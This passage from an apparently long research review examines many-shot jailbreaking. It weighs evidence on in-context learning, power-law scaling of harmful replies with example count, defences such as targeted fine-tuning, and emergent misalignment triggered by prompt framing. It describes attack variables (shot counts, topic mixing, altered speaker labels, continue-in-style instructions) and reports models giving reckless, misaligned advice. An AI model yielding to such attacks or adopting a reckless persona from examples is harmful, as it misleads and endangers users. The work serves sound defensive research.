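Later training can strengthen the habit. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with versions that had gone through instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. When every label was flipped, the original models' accuracy fell as low as 31%, but the tuned models' accuracy never dropped below the level of guessing. Yet the tuned models did better with abstract labels, by 9.6 points at the smallest size, so instruction tuning apparently hadn't damaged their ability to learn a rule from examples. It seems more likely to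 have changed the prior, although an experiment with a fixed number of shots can't distinguish a lower intercept from a flatter slope. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training on arbitrary labels, none of them flipped, restored the ability to follow flipped labels.

All these prompts were short compared with those used in many-shot attacks. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues ran the flipped-label test with much longer prompts, using sentences about finance, and found that enough examples can override a tendency from pretraining. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* reuses their test and reports that it takes substantially more examples to get a model to follow the flipped labels than to change its persona.

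Studies from 2025 disagree about how far this extends to small models. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, argues that open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot learn flipped labels from a few examples, and reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. That figure is uninformative because the rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible.

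The accuracies in the same paper are more informative. Eight flipped examples lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on one set of film reviews from 90.4% to 47.4%, whereas a single flipped example lowered it by only 5 to 10 points on sentiment tasks. With eight examples, the most the experiment tried, the model had moved far from the original rule but wasn't following either rule consistently. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with little more than 1 billion parameters learned some flipped-label tasks, so the size threshold that Wei and colleagues found no longer looks firm.

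Larger models are not always more flexible, either. In *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) asked models including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B to label the emotions in social media posts. Even when the models saw correctly labelled examples, their answers were closer to those they gave after seeing random labels than to the human annotators' labels. This effect was stronger in larger models. However, the annotators' judgements were subjective and followed no rule as simple as swapping two words, so a few examples may not have been enough to learn from.

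*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) compares prompting with fine-tuning on tasks where the model has to swap its usual "yes" and "no" answers. Prompting did badly, and fine-tuning did significantly better. With fewer than ten examples, part of the gap doesn't reflect better learning, because a fine-tuned model that has learned nothing yet will guess, and guessing scores better than confidently giving the old answer. The rest of the gap counts against Chen and colleagues' view that reading harmful examples is approximately equivalent to training on them.

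### Whether a new label is a new task

Pan and colleagues concede that what they call task learning might be an advanced form of recognition. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, develop this into the main objection to the abstract-label results. Only the symbols are new, so a model can get those answers right in two familiar steps. It judges the review as usual, then finds a similar review in the prompt and copies its symbol.

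To test the objection, the researchers trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the training had contained. Models trained on linear rules with a wide range of labels could handle labels they had never seen. When the researchers replaced the linear rule with a quadratic one, the models failed, and training on more labels didn't help.

Wang and colleagues then tested Llama-3-8B on a random linear function that sorted word vectors (the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model) into ten classes, a rule very unlikely to have appeared in pretraining. The model's accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing, although it was much better at recalling pairs that the prompt repeated. Classifying word vectors is an unusual task for a language model, so the failure doesn't show that the model would also miss a new rule expressed in ordinary language.

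Copying explains some of what models do with examples. In *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied models with up to 40 billion parameters and separated tasks that the models recognised from tasks that they did not. On unrecognised tasks, the models repeated the label of the example most similar to the final question, and did badly if no example was similar. On recognised tasks with no similar example, one example worked nearly as well as several. More shots can therefore improve a score by making a close match more likely, without the model learning a general rule.

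Other experiments from 2025 give more support to the idea of real learning. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained small models on linear functions and varied the functions' diversity. With little diversity, the models could learn a function from a prompt only if it was similar to those in their training. Above a certain level of diversity, they could learn functions from anywhere in the task space. This is consistent with the failure on quadratic rules if a model can learn new rules of a kind it has practised but has trouble with new kinds of rule.

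The best evidence from full-sized language models comes from changing the words in the examples and leaving the labels alone. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) replaced some of the vocabulary with unrelated words. In one version the replacement was consistent, so "school" might become "apple" every time. In the other it varied from one appearance to the next, so there was no fixed substitution to work out. The researchers replaced the same set of words in both versions, so recognising a known task should help about equally in each. Any advantage for the consistent version should therefore come from working out the substitutions from the prompt.

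With 20 examples, four base models did better on the consistent version in 13 of 16 comparisons, by up to 9.5 points. For Llama-3.1-8B on product reviews, the advantage was 4.7 points with five examples and 10.1 with fifty. An instruction-tuned version of the same model had a similar advantage, so further training had not removed this kind of learning. The effect is modest, and the models already knew how to judge a product review, but pretraining can't have supplied the substitutions because they were random.

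de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that in-context learning satisfies the formal definition of learning but is not a robust form of it. The experiments used four models, among them GPT-4o, and nine tasks such as checking whether a string of digits contains an even number of zeros. Artificial alphabets made it hard for the models to rely on what they knew of language. Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, the longest prompts in the tests, and fell when the final questions differed from the examples. In half of the tasks, older statistical methods such as decision trees beat the models' average. De Wynter's explanation is that the models pick up statistical regularities in the prompt instead of the rule that produced them. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, also take a middle position, that in-context learning goes beyond memorised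 training data but falls short of an independent symbolic algorithm.

### From labels to harmful answers

Many-shot jailbreaking can only be new learning if models can learn from a prompt, and they can, within limits. They can learn a new label, a new meaning for a word, or a new rule of a familiar kind, but the evidence that they can learn an entirely new kind of rule is weak. An insulting manner is a simpler pattern than a substitution cipher, and a many-shot prompt contains more examples than nearly all of these experiments used. A model could therefore plausibly learn to be insulting from the prompt even if its pretraining data had contained no insults.

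Jailbreaks may not work this way. Text in which people consistently call good films bad must be rare, so a model given flipped labels has to learn the rule from the examples or draw on something very unusual in what it already knows. Hostile characters and harmful instructions, however, are common in pretraining text. When a model has already learned a behaviour in pretraining, recognition is probably the easier route, since even the smallest models that Pan and colleagues tested could manage it. This supports revival only indirectly, because nothing had suppressed recognition in their tasks.

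The tasks are also narrow, since a label is one choice from a short list, whereas a harmful answer may run to several paragraphs. At most, experiments on labels support the idea that a model can learn a manner of answering or a disposition to comply from the prompt, but not that it can learn the knowledge some harmful answers need.

The biggest obstacle to applying these results to many-shot jailbreaking is that an ordinary many-shot prompt has no rule linking questions to kinds of answer. The assistant behaves badly in every example, so the labels are all the same and shuffling them would change nothing. The comparison that separates recognition from learning in film reviews therefore has no direct counterpart. To create one, experimenters would have to make the bad behaviour depend on the question, as with the invented assistant that is rude only about even numbers. A model that recognised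 a rude character without learning the rule would be rude about odd numbers too.

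## Measurements on deployed models: how harmful answers rise with the number of examples

An ordinary many-shot prompt contains no rule to flip, so researchers who test the attack on real assistants measure how the chance of a harmful answer rises with the number of examples, and whether safety training changes that rise. The most detailed measurements come from the 2024 tests by Anil and colleagues. The models they tested are obsolete, but one finding still matters to the dispute because at first sight it looks like direct evidence that the attack revives pretraining behaviour.

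### How often the attack succeeded

Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0 on harmful requests in four categories, with up to 205 examples before each request. An automated classifier labelled each reply as harmful or not. It was right on about 98% of hand-labelled answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies.

| Shots | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
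|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

The rates had not levelled off when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens (words or parts of words). On other tasks the attack worked with fewer examples. Claude 2.0 insulted users in about half its replies after 8 examples and in more than 90% after 256. On yes-or-no questions about psychopathic traits, around 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all adopt the bad answers. Requests about violence, however, succeeded less than 40% of the time even with 205 examples. Anil and colleagues' summary, that the attack fails with 5 examples and succeeds consistently with 256, is fair for some tasks, but it fits less well for violence and for insults, which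 were already common at 8.

If refusal is a separate obstacle, we would expect a gap between insults and harmful requests, because the insult test gave the model nothing to refuse. But the two tests also applied different standards. The standard for insults was low, since a reply counted as insulting if any part of it was rude.

Some members of the team repeated the attack with separate code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of 200 requests to Claude 2.0. The best earlier attack on that model in HarmBench's own results had succeeded on 2%.

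### The power law

Counting harmful replies is a poor measure when there are hardly any. In the violence category Claude 2.0 gave none at 4 shots and none at 16, so the count can't show whether the extra twelve examples had any effect. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that a model gave to harmful answers written in advance, which can rise long before the model produces such an answer itself. The average followed a power law:

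**−E[log P] = C × n^(−α) + K**

- P is the model's probability for the prepared harmful answer after n examples. Its logarithm is negative, because P is less than 1, and the minus sign makes the result positive. A smaller result means a more successful attack.
- E is the average over many requests and sets of examples.
- C sets the starting level. If K is zero, C is the value at one shot.
- α sets how fast the value falls as n grows.
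- K is a floor, which the value approaches with more examples but never goes below.

When K is zero, the law is a straight line on a log-log plot. C sets the line's intercept and α sets its slope.

For a yes-or-no question with C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the value after one example is 4, which corresponds to a probability of about 2% for the harmful answer. After 16 examples the value is 1 (37%), and after 256 it is 0.25 (78%). If K were 0.5, the probability could never pass 61%, however long the prompt.

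Suppose safety training doubles C to 8. The attacker then needs 64 examples to reach 37% and 1,024 to reach 78%, four times as many in each case. If the training had instead halved α to 0.25, the same two levels would take 256 and 65,536 examples. With α at zero, extra examples would have no effect. Here too, a developer gains more from lowering the slope than from raising the intercept.

The scale measures how improbable a harmful answer is, so a higher intercept means a safer model. Anil and colleagues write in one figure caption that safety training lowers the intercept, but in the main text they write that safety training raises it. They also describe the intercept as the chance of a harmful answer with no examples. Strictly, the formula does not work at zero examples, and in an appendix they fit a variant that does.

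The measure is weaker when the answers are long. A prepared answer several sentences long typically scored in the hundreds, and even a model certain to comply would get a high score, because it could have worded the same content in many other ways. The prepared answers usually came from the same collection as the examples, so the score may have fallen partly because the model picked up their length and style. Dai and Patel saw something similar in 2026, when Llama-3.1-8B copied the opening phrase of the examples even while refusing. Style can't fully explain the fall, because actual harmful replies also became more common, and the yes-or-no questions, where wording hardly matters, followed the same kind of curve.

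### What safety training changed

Anil and colleagues fitted the law to versions of a model saved at successive points in its safety training, testing insults during supervised training and both insults and deception during reinforcement learning. In every case, training raised the intercept but did not reduce the slope. A model further along in training was less likely to misbehave when the prompt contained few examples, but each doubling of the number of examples still gave the attacker the same proportional improvement.

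Reinforcement learning can change how sharply a model concentrates its probability on its most likely words, much as changing the temperature setting does. This effect was not the main cause of the higher intercept, because when the researchers varied the temperature directly, the intercept moved far less than it had during training.

"Many-shot Jailbreaking" also reports supervised training aimed at the attack itself. The training set contained prompts with one to ten examples, some harmful and some harmless, and always ended with a good answer. After about a billion tokens of this training, the model was tested with up to 30 examples. The intercept for harmful answers rose again, and the slope stayed about the same. For prompts full of good examples, the slope fell to roughly zero, apparently because the model now gave good answers anyway and more examples did not help. Reinforcement learning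 on attack prompts of up to ten examples, in a smaller version of Claude 2.0, also raised the intercept for harmful answers without reducing the slope. Neither kind of training noticeably shifted the floor K.

### Two explanations for an unchanged slope

Both readings can explain this, and the 2024 curves fit them equally well. On the revival reading, safety training lowered the prior probability of a behaviour from pretraining but left the behaviour itself intact, so each harmful example is as strong evidence as before. On the new-learning reading, safety training made the model behave well by default but didn't change its general ability to learn from a prompt, so it learns bad behaviour from the examples as fast as before.

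The intercept and slope of the power law also differ in meaning from those in the two-behaviour formula, though both explanations treat them as the same. In the two-behaviour formula, a lower prior means the attacker needs a fixed number of extra shots (nine in the earlier example), whatever level of success the attacker wants. In the power law, a higher C multiplies the number of shots needed, so that 16 became 64 and 256 became 1,024. With K at zero, doubling C in the example is the same as counting every four shots as one. That looks more like each example having a quarter of its original effect than like a lower prior.

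This counts against the strict version of revival, in which safety training changes only the prior. It counts equally against the claim that safety training leaves learning untouched, because a model that had become four times slower to learn from harmful examples would produce exactly this curve. But the data may not be precise enough to settle the matter. In the tests with long answers, the highest and lowest values on a plot differ by less than a factor of two, and over so narrow a range it is hard to tell whether training multiplied the curve by a constant or added a constant to it.

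The unchanged slope is weak evidence for or against the weakened-refusal reading, because training on prompts of ten examples might not prepare a model for longer ones. But the slope was also unchanged for insults, where refusal played no part.

### Harmless tasks follow the same kind of curve

Anil and colleagues also measured in-context learning on six harmless question sets, covering topics including logic, trivia and common sense. The probability of the right answer followed power laws there too. They take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning rely on related mechanisms, so they worry that blocking the jailbreak could damage in-context learning.

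The comparison is loose because the harmless tasks were run on the base model for Claude 2.0, while the attacks were run mostly on models that had been through safety training. The similar curves also don't establish a common cause, since very different processes can follow the same kind of curve. Cooling coffee and radioactive decay, for example, both follow exponential curves.

Anil and colleagues describe two mechanisms that would each produce a power law. In both, a single component of the model gathers information from all the examples and passes on the average. In the first, the quirks of individual examples cancel out as the number of examples, n, grows, and the attack's expected success approaches its limit with an error proportional to 1/n. In the second, the component also gives some attention to the marker at the very start of the prompt, and that share shrinks at the same rate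 as examples are added. The first is a little like working out what the examples have in common, whereas the second is only dilution. Neither mechanism shows whether the information passed on picks out an old behaviour or supplies a new one. Both also imply the same exponent for every model, but the measured slopes varied.

A curve that looks like a power law may not be one. In attacks that repeat a request many times with small variations, *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that the exponent drifted as attempts increased and that the hardest prompts eventually dominated the curve. Many-shot curves also average over requests of unequal difficulty, so a smooth curve could hide sudden changes on individual requests.

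Harmful and harmless examples follow the same kind of curve, so no special mechanism is needed to explain jailbreaks. An entirely different kind of curve for harmful examples would have been a real problem for the new-learning reading. But in-context learning includes both recognising behaviour learned in pretraining and learning new behaviour from the prompt, so showing that the attack depends on it doesn't settle which one is happening. It would be more informative to change one curve experimentally and see whether the other changes with it.

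### Larger models

Anil and colleagues attacked models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning. The larger models tended to need fewer examples before they gave harmful answers, and their likelihood of giving one rose faster as examples were added.

This gives some support to the new-learning explanation, because in Pan and colleagues' label experiments the ability to learn a new rule from examples depended heavily on model size, while the ability to recognise a known task barely did. But larger models also absorb more from pretraining, including more kinds of unpleasant character, and may be better at recognising which one appears in a prompt.

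In an appendix, Anil and colleagues report that a single law described the results of an older family of models, with up to 52 billion parameters, on two harmless tests, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics). In that law, model size changes only an added constant, not the slope. The law did not fit the results on questions about psychopathic traits. So although the harmful and harmless curves have a similar general form, model size may affect them differently. That would weaken the case for a single mechanism, though the steeper slopes and the constant ones come from different model families.

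Larger models are more vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking, but this trend doesn't hold for jailbreaks in general. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) surveys published trends and lists the many-shot result as the case where larger models do worse. Other work in the survey found no relation between size and resistance to jailbreaks within model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters, or found that larger models gained more from each adversarial training example. Small models can also seem safe because they are less capable. *JailMeter* (2026), which re-evaluated 11 jailbreak methods on 12 GPT and Llama models, attributes some of the lower success rates on small models to their failure to follow complicated prompts. A small model that is unaffected by 30 harmful examples may likewise have failed to pick up the pattern.

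### A defence that flattened the slope

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reports a different result for training against the attack. Panickssery also worked on the 2024 study. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 conversations. Some were many-shot attacks that ended with the model refusing or, after a run of insults, answering politely. Others were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, included to preserve normal abilities.

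For insults, the slope flattened from −0.013 to 0.001, so further examples no longer helped the attacker. On two sets of harmful requests that the model had not trained on, the slope ended slightly above zero. On a third set it flattened but stayed negative, at −0.011, which is odd because the training data had included requests from that set. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that an attack using requests from this set would begin to work at about 256 examples, well beyond the 48 they could test.

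Fine-tuning also improved the model's actual replies. With 48 insulting examples in the prompt, two AI judges rated 3–4% of the original model's replies as appropriate, compared with 97–100% after fine-tuning. On the three sets of harmful requests, the share of appropriate replies rose from 54–79% to 96–99%.

Fine-tuning seemed to leave ordinary in-context learning intact. The model did as well after fine-tuning as before on a task where it had to work out from up to 64 examples how to turn strings of ones and zeros into the words "even" and "odd". The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous, though the judges preferred the original model's style in everyday conversation. The in-context learning result is encouraging, but it comes from one test, and the number puzzles in the training data may have helped to protect that ability.

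Ackerman and Panickssery think they succeeded where the 2024 study failed because of how they varied the training prompts. If a user's message contains the special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, the company hosting the model can strip them out. An attacker then has to use makeshift labels, which appeared in half the attacks in the training data. Ackerman and Panickssery report that without such labels in the training data, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set.

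Prompt length may matter at least as much. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with up to 49 harmful answers or 65 insults, and tested on up to 48. A flat line within the range used in training doesn't guarantee a flat line beyond it. Ackerman and Panickssery point out that the 2024 slopes stayed constant into the hundreds of shots, but those models hadn't received this training.

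This result is a counterexample to the strict version of revival, because safety training did change the slope here. In the comparison with makeshift labels, the intercept for insults was 0.37 both before and after fine-tuning, while the slope went from −0.013 to 0.005. The result is still compatible with a looser version, in which the model may have learned that a user-supplied record of an assistant behaving badly is no evidence about how it should behave itself. The ratio P+/P− in the two-behaviour formula would then fall to about 1, and some other prompt could still bring out the old behaviour.

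One of Ackerman and Panickssery's side experiments fits this explanation. They also trained the model to predict the bad replies inside the attack prompts, hoping it would learn to distinguish the user's text from its own. The slopes became much flatter. They dropped the method because the model might have been learning the bad behaviour, but even if it was, lengthening the prompt helped the attack less than before. The effect of the examples seems to have depended on whose words the model took them to be.

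The defence also fits the new-learning reading, if a model can learn not to imitate one kind of example while still learning from others. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the attack and useful in-context learning are a single ability that developers can only weaken as a whole.

If many-shot jailbreaking works by weakening refusal, training the model to refuse in long prompts should help, and it did. But another result is hard to explain by prompt length. Before any fine-tuning, replacing the standard markers with makeshift labels raised the share of appropriate replies on the harmful sets to between 99% and 100%, even though the examples were unchanged and the prompts were about as long. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the model was too small to make sense of the unfamiliar labels. Similar changes did not protect Claude 2.0 in the 2024 tests.

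When Anil and colleagues placed short notes before and after a prompt with 205 examples, warning Claude 2.0 that the question might be a trick, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 2%. Putting 20 examples of refusals at the start of the prompt reduced it only to 54%. A small drop is expected if good and bad examples carry equal weight as evidence, because 20 is few against 205. The warning's effect is harder to explain by counting examples. The warning also left the model itself unchanged, so a defence can work very well without showing whether the behaviour is still stored in the model.

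### Frontier models in 2026

Newer models generally resist jailbreaks better, according to *JailMeter*, but they differ greatly. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were jailbroken, and the costs varied more than a hundredfold. These figures cover jailbreaks in general and don't isolate the effect of examples.

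Two groups tested example-based prompts on GPT-5.4 and got different results. Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, found that a handful of plain harmful examples never worked, although the same material sometimes worked when presented differently. Zhang and colleagues, as described earlier, saw success rise as they added harmful examples. The results also differ without any examples, since direct requests succeeded 11% of the time for Zhang and colleagues and never for Polyakov and Kuznetsov. The groups probably chose different requests or used different definitions of a harmful answer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends recording the judge and its threshold for success, and sending the unaltered request as many times as the attack is allowed to try. These steps would make such results easier to compare.

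Neither group used anything close to hundreds of examples, and on harmful requests Claude 2.0 would also have looked safe after eight.

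## Experiments that change the examples: topic, variety and framing

An experimenter can keep the number of examples fixed and change their topic, their variety, or how the prompt presents them. If only the length of the prompt matters, these changes should make no difference. Such experiments can show what a model takes from each example, which counting harmful answers as the prompt grows does not.

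### Examples on a different topic

Anil and colleagues had a practical reason to vary the topic. Someone who wants instructions for a biological weapon has no such instructions to use as examples in the prompt. The attack would be more dangerous if examples on other subjects worked just as well.

In one experiment, every prompt ended with a request about deception, one of four categories of harmful request. The examples before it came from deception, from discrimination alone, or from all three of the other categories. The discrimination examples failed to get Claude 2.0 to answer the deception requests, but examples from all three other categories worked about as well as deception examples.

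Deception was a favourable case for mixed examples. When Anil and colleagues made each category the target in turn, mixed examples from the other three were usually less effective than matched ones, though success still rose steadily with the number of examples. In their HarmBench replication, examples from the same category as the request also helped, especially in short prompts, but the attack worked without them. The evidence that narrow examples fail is more limited, because the published curves cover only discrimination examples with deception requests.

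Prompts with the same number of examples therefore had very different effects, which counts against the strict version of the weakened-refusal reading. However, Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for varied topics in newer open models.

### Two explanations for the effect of variety

On the revival reading, varied examples favour an assistant that is generally willing to comply. Suppose a model learned in pretraining about two kinds of bad assistant, a bigot who would refuse to help with deception and one that complies with anything. Before any examples, the bigot is 19 times as probable. Both are equally likely to give the answers in the discrimination examples, so the ratio stays at 19 to 1 however many of these the attacker adds, and the chance of getting help with deception can't rise above 1 in 20. Now suppose the attacker adds examples from other categories, each ten times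 as probable from the assistant that complies with anything. Two of these make that assistant more probable than the bigot, by 100 to 19.

The new-learning explanation comes from ordinary machine learning, where models trained on varied examples usually generalise more widely. A model trained on one kind of case may learn a rule that holds only for that kind, while a model trained on varied cases is more likely to learn what they have in common. If a prompt acts like training, discrimination examples teach the model to voice prejudice, and examples from three categories teach it to comply with harmful requests in general.

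Under both explanations, the model ends up generally willing to comply. They differ on whether this disposition existed before the model read the prompt, and the topic test can't show which is right. Pretraining text is full of people who answer whatever they are asked, so the experiment tested only a disposition already found in that text.

The failure of the narrow examples does bear on the more specific claim that reading examples is approximately equivalent to training on them. In *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen and Llama models to comply with a single category of harmful request. The models then complied nearly as readily with requests in all the other categories, with a model trained on privacy violations as the main exception. Narrow examples in Claude 2.0's prompt did not have this broad effect. The contrast is only mild evidence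 against Chen and colleagues' account, because the models and the harmful categories differ, and reinforcement learning may have had a much stronger effect than a prompt.

### What the examples cannot supply

The topic test is more informative about knowledge. Examples about discrimination, violence and illegal goods don't contain the facts needed to answer a request about something else, so a correct and detailed answer must draw on what the model already knew, like the recipe in the supermarket example. Some form of revival almost certainly supplies this part of a harmful answer. Someone who favours the new-learning reading can accept this and still hold that the model learned from the prompt to use that knowledge harmfully.

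It is unclear how much knowledge the test required. Anil and colleagues' classifier did not check whether answers were accurate, so a confident but useless reply could count as a success. A model can also do harm on the subject of deception with fluent writing and few specialised facts. Any knowledge it did use need not have come from pretraining, since later training can also add facts.

The attacker who matters most for safety has no examples of weapon instructions. Varied examples on other subjects might overcome the model's refusal, but they can't supply information the model never learned. Removing dangerous material from pretraining could therefore protect against this attacker even if models can learn a harmful disposition from a prompt. It would protect less against someone who can put textbooks in the context window. Anil and colleagues separately raise the possibility that long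 prompts of this kind might give a model abilities it otherwise lacks.

### Changing the labels on the speakers

Developers could watch for the labels that mark the user's and the assistant's turns, so Anil and colleagues tested three alternatives in their insult experiment. They swapped the two labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". Each change moved the intercept substantially but left the slope about the same. The changes seemed to make the attack more effective, possibly because the altered prompts were unlike anything in safety training. Revival and new learning can both explain why the slope barely changed, as they could after safety training.

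Swapping the labels is the most curious of the three changes because it makes the model write its insults under the user's label. Safety training shapes what the assistant says, and may do little to restrain a model that is writing the user's turns. This can't be the whole explanation, however, because the other two changes didn't reverse the roles.

### The same harmful answers as behaviour or as documents

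A larger change is to stop presenting the harmful text as an assistant's behaviour. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, a study of emergent misalignment, where a model that has learned a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers first saw the effect after fine-tuning, for example on insecure code, and Afonin and colleagues later produced it with examples in a prompt.

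Liu and colleagues put eight harmful answers in each prompt, all giving reckless advice about either money or extreme sports. One version presented them as an assistant's replies to users' questions, followed by a new question and a space for the next reply. The other presented the same answers, word for word and in the same order, as documents to consult, without the users' questions. The researchers then put 64 questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro, many unrelated to the advice, and repeated the test with ten separate sets of answers for each subject. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the replies, counting a reply as misaligned if it was coherent but clearly at odds with human values.

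The table shows the percentage of misaligned replies. The strict set excludes every question close to money, physical risk, medicine, crime or people in acute difficulty. The 35 remaining questions cover topics such as wishes, philosophy and creative writing.

| Subject of the harmful answers | Questions | Shown as assistant's replies | Shown as documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | All 64 | 30.6 | 0.6 |
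| Extreme sports | All 64 | 32.3 | 0.8 |
| Finance | Strict 35 | 28.6 | 1.1 |
| Extreme sports | Strict 35 | 31.4 | 1.4 |

On the full set, the gaps were 30.0 points for finance and 31.6 for sports, and all ten sets of answers produced a gap in the same direction. Human raters checked 320 replies without knowing which prompt had produced each one. They judged 31.3% of the replies misaligned after financial examples and none after financial documents, so the result doesn't depend on the AI judge.

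Gemini's answers to a question about loneliness after moving abroad differed with the framing of the harmful examples. When the examples appeared as an assistant's replies, its answer was to cut off all contact with friends and family back home. When they appeared as documents, its answer was to learn a few phrases of the language and get to know people.

Prompt length can't explain this. Both versions were short and contained the same harmful text, and most of the questions gave the model no reason to refuse.

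### Which part of the presentation mattered

The two versions differed in several ways at once, so Liu and colleagues took one set of eight financial answers and changed the presentation step by step.

| Presentation of the same eight answers | Misaligned replies (%) |
|---|---|
| Assistant's replies to users | 37.5 |
| Documents | 0.0 |
| Documents without a heading | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers, labelled as bad examples | 0.0 |
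| Questions and answers, labelled as case reports | 0.8 |
| Log of an assistant's responses | 3.9 |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in that style | 52.3 |
| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0 |

The model needed both harmful content and some cue to continue it before it gave misaligned replies. A question-and-answer layout had almost no effect when the prompt labelled the answers as mistakes or as reports about other people. An instruction to imitate the text had a very large effect, even when the text was in documents. But the instruction had no effect by itself. When Liu and colleagues paired it with sensible advice of the same length, none of the replies to the strict questions were misaligned, compared with 54.3% for the harmful advice on either subject.

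This helps explain why new speaker labels didn't stop the attack on Claude 2.0. With any labels, the prompt is still a list of questions and insulting answers followed by a new question, and another insult would continue the pattern.

The apparent source of the harmful answers also mattered, at least for one model. Liu and colleagues placed them either in the assistant's earlier turns or in a software tool's output, and added the instruction to continue. Gemini gave misaligned replies 45–52% of the time in both cases. Grok 4.1 did so 35% of the time for finance and 19% for sports when the answers were in the assistant's turns, but less than 2% of the time when they came from a tool. Without the instruction, neither model exceeded 5% in any version. Ackerman and Panickssery's defence also hints that the effect of examples depends on who the model treats as their source.

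### Did a character come back?

None of the eight pieces of financial advice shows how to answer someone who is lonely, yet Gemini's answer was still reckless. The revival reading can explain this. Reckless advisers appear throughout pretraining text, and a person who is careless with a client's savings is likely to be careless about other things. Once the examples have made such a character probable, the model can predict what that character would say on any subject.

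Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment after fine-tuning in much the same way. They argue that training on an answer makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. They cite experiments in which models trained on insecure code became broadly misaligned, except when the user in the training examples had explicitly asked for insecure code. Writing the same code on request is not a sign of malice. The document condition may work similarly, since consulting a source that contains bad advice is weak evidence about the reader's character.

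How far the behaviour spread also fits revival fairly well. If the model had learned from the examples in the way the new-learning reading predicts, the effect should have been strongest on questions closest to the examples and weaker on those further away. Calculated from the published figures, the rate on the 29 questions outside the strict set was about 33% for both subjects, compared with 29% and 31% on the strict questions. The rate fell only slightly when the questions moved from money and danger to philosophy and wishes.

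Another comparison suggests that the model didn't need the examples to learn the behaviour. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with a description of a misaligned persona, Gemini gave misaligned replies 69% of the time for the financial version and 42% for the sports version. In the same experiment, the examples produced 41% and 23%. A short description can't teach a model in detail how a reckless adviser talks, so the model must have learned that before the prompt.

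New learning can still explain the spread if the model learned a broad rule, such as "give reckless advice", and applied it everywhere. Learning that rule differs little from selecting a reckless character, because the rule consists of familiar ideas. Misaligned replies also did not increase on about two-fifths of the questions in the strict set, so if the prompt revived a character, that character didn't affect every answer.

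### Spread from a prompt and spread from training

Evidence from fine-tuning complicates the comparison between prompts and training. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned open models on narrow harmful data and measured how far each test question was from that data in the original model's internal activity. The further away a question was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance increased. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not simply switch on a general evil persona.

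They also gave four of the original models eight examples in the prompt, with no fine-tuning. The decline with distance disappeared. The correlation averaged +0.43, but was close to zero in one model and above 0.7 in two others. Taken at face value, this suggests that bad behaviour spreads the way a character would when it comes from a prompt, and the way a learned skill would when it comes from fine-tuning.

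The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the examples in the prompt were openly evil answers to eight broad questions, whereas the fine-tuning data in this comparison was insecure code. Li and colleagues also appear to have measured distance from the fine-tuning data in both cases. If so, there was little reason to expect a decline with prompting, because the prompt contained none of that data. A better test would use the same narrow examples in the prompt and the training set, and measure distance from those examples in both cases.

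Training a model on text and putting it in a prompt also seem to have different effects when the text doesn't show the assistant's own behaviour. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model only on third-person stories about human characters can shift the assistant's own traits. Documents full of bad advice, however, barely affected Gemini when they were only in its prompt. This isn't a direct comparison, because stories about people and excerpts of advice are different material.

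### More examples, less spread

Liu and colleagues varied the number of examples from 2 to 64, and also tested a set of false beliefs that were not harmful in themselves. In Gemini, misalignment spread less from financial advice to other questions as the number of examples grew, whereas many-shot jailbreaking becomes more effective with more examples. The table gives the percentage of coherent replies that were misaligned.

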